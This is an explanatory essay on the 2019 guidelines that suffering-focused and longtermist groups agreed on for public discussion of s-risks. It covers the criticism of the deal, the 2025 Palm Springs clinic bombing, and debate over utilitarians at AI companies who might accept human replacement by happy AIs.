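People working on s-risks had to decide how to talk about them in public. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation, whose research group became the Center on Long-Term Risk the following year, tried to settle this by agreement with people who wanted humanity to have a long and happy future.

### What each side undertook

The agreement took the form of two sets of guidelines. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, addressed writers who give priority to suffering. They worried about readers who combine three beliefs:

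- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- One should always maximise expected value by one's own lights, whatever other people think.
- One should take one's ideas literally and pursue them in unconventional ways.

Someone who holds all three beliefs might try to cause human extinction or obstruct people working to prevent it. Vollmer and colleagues expected any such attempt to fail or backfire, and to make outcasts of everyone working to reduce suffering. They were already arguing against the second belief and regarded the third as a core idea of effective altruism, so they asked writers to do less to promote the first.

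The request covered every kind of public communication, from social media to scholarly publications. Writers were to imagine their least sophisticated reader and ask whether that person might conclude that extinction is a good idea. They could still share riskier texts privately with other researchers.

Nick Beckstead, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, wrote the guidelines for the other side. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) addressed organisations that write about extinction and the distant future.

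| | Suffering-focused writers | Writers on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | Discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how the future could be bad overall | Acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives |
| Moral disagreement | Include some of the best arguments against your own position | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject |
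| Further help | Promote compromise, and mention other ways to improve the future | Mention ways to prevent astronomical harm, if you are comfortable doing so and the audience is receptive |
| If the advice conflicts with the truth | Choose honesty | Choose the truth, and do not cite or support work you think is weak |

Five organisations, including Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, as did Ord, MacAskill, Bostrom and Shulman. Both documents also rejected serious violence in the name of doing good, in almost the same words. One of their examples was robbing a bank at gunpoint to give the money to a noble cause. They said that people who commit or advocate such acts were not welcome in the effective altruism community, and asked readers to report them.

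In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded the Foundation $1 million over two years. Beckstead was one of the two staff members who investigated the grant, which averaged $500,000 a year, about half the Foundation's 2020 budget of $994,000. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations* that it too valued preventing suffering but had felt ambivalent about the Foundation's work, which it thought could do harm if people communicated it carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage work on objectives that different value systems share.

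### Knutsson's criticism

Knutsson, who had worked for the Foundation's research group, received both documents in July 2019 and soon asked to have no further connection with it. In an essay that October, Knutsson (2019) argued that the arrangement let a funder narrow a philosophical debate. The Foundation was asking people, including university employees, to say less in favour of pessimism about the future. It also suggested that they cite Beckstead's dissertation, which defends nearly the opposite view. Beckstead was helping to decide whether to fund the Foundation at the time.

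The essay quotes a message from Stefan Torges, one of the Foundation's directors, who accepted that his side would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". Torges thought the bargain worthwhile because the Foundation had already been able to comment on a forthcoming book by Ord and on important articles by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He expected both to reach far more readers than the Foundation could.

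Another complaint concerns *The World Destruction Argument*. After a journal had accepted the paper, Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused and Torges let the matter drop. Knutsson also reports being told that funding would be likely for someone who followed the guidelines. A suggestion like Torges's is harder to turn down when it comes from an organisation that also gives out grants. The Foundation's own fund made six grants in 2019, worth $221,306 in total.

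Knutsson gathered from a conversation with one of the Effective Altruism Foundation's managers that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. In its review of the year, the Foundation said it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and mentioned this grant as an example. This links the grant to the guidelines but does not show that it depended on them. Knutsson asked both organisations about this in the autumn. Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its public page. According to Knutsson's record of the exchange with the Foundation, Torges sent two short replies and declined to share more or discuss it further.

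The Foundation published both sets of guidelines in December 2019. It admitted that it should have published them sooner and should have consulted more people first. Knutsson does not claim to have proved every suspicion in the essay, and describes Torges as someone who sincerely wants to help those who suffer.

### Was it a fair trade?

Both parties apparently gained. The Foundation said that until 2018, people concerned with existential risks had hardly worked with people concerned with s-risks. In May 2019, its workshop near San Francisco drew 21 researchers from leading institutes and AI companies, some of whom Beckstead had invited. The other party could expect fewer public arguments that its work was harmful. The Foundation also thought many of its recommendations were worth following even if it got nothing in return, so by its own standards it gave up little.

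A deal can benefit both parties and still be lopsided. The Nash solution gives less to the side that would do worse without an agreement. A small charity hoping for a large grant usually needs the deal more than the funder does, so under the Nash solution we should expect the bargain to favor the funder, though that doesn't make it fair.

One commenter on the Foundation's review thought the terms were uneven, because classical utilitarians already consider astronomical suffering terrible and lose little by mentioning it, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. The Foundation replied that both documents recommend discussing moral uncertainty, that balanced arguments are more persuasive anyway, and that most people it had consulted were in favour. The commenter then accepted that the exchange might be fair, though the two sides were making different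 kinds of concession.

The harder problem is that some people were expected to make concessions they had not agreed to. If the Foundation gained 10 units and its partners gained 10, while independent writers lost 5, the Foundation and its partners would still have every reason to sign. Ord had conceded that a moral trade can make the world worse by the standards of people outside it, and Knutsson was one of those people.

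Readers could also lose, because they learn something from how many experts hold a view. If four of ten researchers expect the future to be bad and three of those four keep quiet, outsiders hear one pessimist among seven voices, or 14 per cent instead of 40. The public then has a distorted picture of what the researchers believe, even though none of them has lied and each may have mentioned the opposing arguments.

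The Foundation accepted this because of the danger of violence. Some invented numbers illustrate how well its remedy fits that danger. Suppose 10 per cent of readers hold the first of the three beliefs, 5 per cent the second and 20 per cent the third, and that the beliefs are independent. Then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or one reader in 1,000, holds all three. Halving the number who hold any one of them would halve the danger. But 99 per cent of the people who expect a bad future lack at least one of the other two beliefs, and their pessimism may be correct. Discouraging the second belief reduces the danger just as much, and nobody seems to lose anything when fewer people feel entitled to overrule everyone else.

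By the standards of bargaining theory, the trade was probably good for those who made it. It would have been easier to defend if the Foundation had published the terms at the start, bound only its own staff, and kept the guidelines clearly separate from its funding. The same commenter suggested two organisations, one to study s-risks while emphasising moral uncertainty and another to argue for suffering-focused views. A similar division now exists between the Center on Long-Term Risk and the more openly suffering-focused Center for Reducing Suffering.

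### Friction between people who want to do good

However, the Center for Reducing Suffering also published an argument for cooperation. *Why altruists should be cooperative* (Vinding, 2020) recommends both ordinary courtesy and a willingness to compromise. Courtesy makes compromise easier, because people seldom make concessions to someone who insults them.

Vinding thinks altruists often quarrel for reasons that have little to do with their goals. People like to show how committed they are, and one way is to attack anyone who departs slightly from the ideal. They also like to be seen opposing a rival group. These quarrels can be just as bitter between people who share values and disagree only about the facts. Two negative utilitarians who disagree about whether AI safety work reduces suffering might get on worse with each other than either does with a classical utilitarian.

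He also gives a reason specific to s-risks, which is that many of the worst scenarios involve conflict or revenge. If altruists needlessly antagonise others, someone who wants to hurt them may attack the things they care about, and few other people would care enough to defend those things.

But Vinding also warns against too much accommodation. The wish to conform and the fear of confrontation can lead people to give up more than a good compromise requires, and he doesn't want anyone to stop defending the victims of extreme suffering. Torges could cite this essay on the value of getting on with powerful allies, and Knutsson could cite it on the danger of deferring to them. The essay gives no rule for telling when cooperation has gone too far. One useful sign might be whether people would be willing to explain a concession in public.

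### The Palm Springs bombing

Vollmer and colleagues said in their guidelines that they knew of no specific cases of the wrongful aggression they feared. On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He died in the attack, which injured four other people and destroyed the clinic's building.

Investigators treated the bombing as terrorism. The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025) attributes it to an ideology that holds that people should not be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. The FBI was more cautious at first, describing the suspect as holding nihilistic views and saying he might have had antinatalist leanings, according to WBHM's *What we know about the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*. In June 2025 federal prosecutors charged a second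 man, alleging that he had helped the bomber. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that the two had met in online antinatalist forums.

The Department of Justice lists antinatalism together with "pro-mortalism", roughly the view that it is better to die than to go on living, but the two positions are different. Antinatalists think it is wrong or unfortunate to bring new people into existence, which does not justify hurting people who already exist. Benatar's best-known arguments are about birth, and Vinding had rejected both violence and the idea that fewer births would be a good way to reduce suffering. The 2019 guidelines had also ruled out this kind of violence years before the attack.

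Even on the attacker's apparent premises, the bombing could achieve almost nothing. About 130 million babies are born each year. Preventing 1,000 births, far more than there is reason to think the attack did, would have reduced one year's total by less than one in 100,000. Patients can also go to another clinic. The bombing's effects on the victims, and on how people regard anyone with unusual views about birth and suffering, were bound to matter far more.

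Officials reacted as the argument from backlash predicts. Fortune reported that Attorney General Pam Bondi called violence against a fertility clinic "unforgivable". The Department of Justice named antinatalism in its account of the motive, so peaceful antinatalists now share a label with the bomber. People who first read about antinatalism in a news story about terrorism are unlikely to look up the arguments for it.

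We cannot estimate the size of such effects from a single attack. Measuring the damage to cooperation would require comparing donations, research partnerships or public attitudes before and after the bombing, and separating its influence from everything else that changed. The case also differs from the one that worried writers on s-risks. The investigators' accounts connect the attacker with views about birth and existence, not with forecasts of astronomical suffering, and bombing one clinic is not an attempt to end civilisation. The event is therefore not a measurement of d, the increase in suffering that a failed attempt would cause.

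The attack also can't show how often such beliefs lead to violence, because bombings get reported but nobody counts the people who hold similar views and harm no one. It does show that the danger is real. It is much weaker evidence for the guidelines' remedy, since advice to effective altruists about how to discuss the distant future would hardly have reached two men in an antinatalist forum.

### Utilitarians and a future of happy AIs

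In *Suicidal Compassion*, published on 9 September 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Earlier warnings about drastic action mostly concerned people who expect the future to be bad.

He fears they will accept the conclusion of the replacement argument, with happy AIs as our replacements. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains part of this reasoning. Most extinction risks threaten to end civilisation, but AIs that killed or disempowered us could still build an interstellar civilisation, so some future value might remain.

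How much risk this could justify depends on two estimates. Let a future in which humans keep control of AI be worth 100 points. Suppose rushing has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, while waiting removes the danger but loses L points through delay. If the AIs that replaced us would create a future worth x points, rushing is worth 80 + 0.2x and waiting is worth 100 − L. Rushing is better if x is greater than 100 − 5L.

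| Points lost through delay (L) | Rushing is better if the AIs' future is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 |
| 5 | 75 |
| 20 | 0 |

A utilitarian who thinks in billions of years should put L close to zero, because a few decades of delay would hardly reduce what a civilisation could eventually achieve. They should therefore rush only if AIs that had killed us would do at least about as well as AIs under human control. Nobody knows whether AIs can be happy. If the replacements would be miserable, x is negative and rushing looks like a far worse gamble.

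In a forum discussion of the article, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, several replies made this point in other ways. A utilitarian may doubt that AIs can have good lives, or expect an AI with the wrong goals to pursue something other than anyone's well-being. Another participant was less sure, since an AI could have unintended goals and still be good at making itself happy. One reply noted that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned about human extinction, which fits badly with the idea that they would welcome it.

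A different objection is that Hendrycks rejects impartial concern because he dislikes its conclusions. The critic pointed out that slave owners would have disliked them too. The critic is right to ask for more argument, but an unwelcome conclusion can still count against a theory. Smart, for example, used one against negative utilitarianism.

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes an alternative theory in which an agent should add up everyone's well-being, weighting each being's by how closely that being is connected to the agent's own pattern of information. Strangers and unfamiliar AIs then count for less. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, written before the September article, objects that the theory divides a fixed amount of concern among identical copies, so if a vast number of copies of one man were already suffering, creating another 100 quadrillion would be hardly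 bad or not bad at all. On that reading, the theory could overlook one of the main ways an s-risk might happen, since software is easy to copy. Rejecting utilitarianism to protect humanity may therefore remove some of the protection for digital minds.

It is hard to establish how many people at AI companies would accept extinction. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, repeats an account of a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. That is a second-hand report about one person, and Page seems to have been arguing that the best kind of intelligence would win, rather than making a case based on total happiness. Knutsson's 2019 essay mentions a young classical utilitarian whose goal was a "hedonic shockwave", apparently a wave of pleasure that would fill the reachable universe. Such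 stories show that these ideas exist, but not that they guide any company's decisions.

The argument for restraint doesn't depend on the number. An AI company that gambled with everyone's lives for the sake of future bliss would be acting alone in the same sense as someone who tried to empty the future. It would be just as exposed to the unilateralist's curse, since the company most hopeful about AI happiness would be the first to go ahead. It would also have far more power to do what it intended, because AI companies are already building the systems in question, while hardly anyone who wants an empty universe has the means to bring one about.

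They can expect hostility too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published on the same day as Hendrycks's article, described an online panic after millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. An Anthropic researcher's resignation post had set it off, not Hendrycks's article, and people were reacting to the risk itself rather than to anyone's moral theory. But they were asking why companies were racing towards something their own staff thought could kill everyone, and an answer about the happiness of future AIs would be unlikely to calm them.

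A deal like Forethought's division of the galaxies would give such utilitarians nearly everything they want. If there were a billion other galaxies within reach, they would give up only about a billionth of the total by leaving humanity the Milky Way. One participant in the forum discussion, who favoured building flourishing AIs, thought there must be a way to build them without wiping out humanity.

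The 2019 guidelines already contained part of this lesson. Beckstead warned that discussing matters of cosmic importance alongside consequentialism could encourage extreme behaviour, and advised writers to mention moral uncertainty and the unilateralist's curse. Vollmer and colleagues asked for less advocacy of the view that the future will be bad. Beckstead asked people who expect an enormously valuable future to state their assumptions, but did not ask them to promote that view less, although it is also dangerous when held by someone who feels entitled to act on it alone.
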